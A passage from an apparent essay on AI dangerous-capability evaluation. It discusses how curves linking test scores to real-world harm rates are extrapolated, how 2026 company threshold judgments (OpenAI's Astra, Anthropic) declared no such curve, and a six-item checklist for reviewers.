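Irregular doesn't prescribe a formula for this curve. The choice of formula matters little unless the crossing point lies beyond the hardest tasks. There, curves that agree at 50% can differ widely at 10%, as the logistic and the Weibull did for task lengths.

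In a separate step from capability to harm, an expert in the threat lists the combinations of capabilities that would make an attack possible. The model poses the risk if it has every capability in at least one combination. To clear the model, the evaluator has to show that it lacks at least one capability from each combination. This method sets pass marks without stating a curve from score to outcome rate, so all the assumptions that a curve would have made explicit are implicit in the choice of pass marks.

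Companies' decisions in 2026 rest on thresholds of this kind. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it later judged to meet that threshold. The threshold includes no success rate, so it gives no outcome rate at which to read off a clearing score, and OpenAI declared no curve to check. Taking precautions because a capability cannot be ruled out resembles the rule that every curve must clear, except that the set consists of whatever possibilities the company's staff take seriously. Anthropic also declared no curve for its judgment about AI research, which relied mainly on staff experience.

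This kind of judgment may be better than a bad curve, particularly when the tests are saturated. But an outsider can't calculate how much the evidence would have to change to reverse the company's conclusion.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can judge an argument that depends on a curve without knowing which curve is right. The developer should supply the items below, filled in here for the new model and the 50% threshold.

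1. **The range covered.** The developer should list every anchor's proxy score, number of participants and number of successes. The anchors run from 40 to 60 in score and from 10% to 20% in outcome rate. The new model and the threshold both lie above those ranges, so the argument depends on extrapolation.

2. **The curves tried.** This includes the ones the developer rejected, the scale of the proxy score, and the date of the choice relative to the new model's test. A developer who reports only the logistic curve on raw scores has left out the log-odds version, which fits equally well and fails the model.

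3. **The floor and the ceiling.** The reviewer should ask how many people succeed without AI and what evidence supports any ceiling below 100%. The same goes for the proxy, where guessing and faulty questions set the limits. A 5% outcome floor alone raises the logistic forecast from 44% to 53%.

4. **The clearing score under each curve.** The six curves give scores from 76.2 to 120, and four of them clear the model. A single figure of 94.2 from the logistic would hide this.

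5. **The distance extrapolated.** The new model is 28 points above the top anchor, or 1.4 times the anchors' span, and about twice their span in log-odds. The developer should also state the steepness it is ruling out, which here is anything that lets the rate climb 30 percentage points over those 28.

6. **The result that would overturn the decision.** Suppose the developer clears the model on the logistic curve and then runs an anchor study with 50 participants on a model that scores 85. The curve predicts about 20 successes. If 24 or more people succeed, a logistic curve through that result and the anchor at 60 puts the new model above 50%. This would happen by chance almost one time in five even if the original curve were right, so the developer should say beforehand whether it would withdraw the model, add safeguards or run a larger study.
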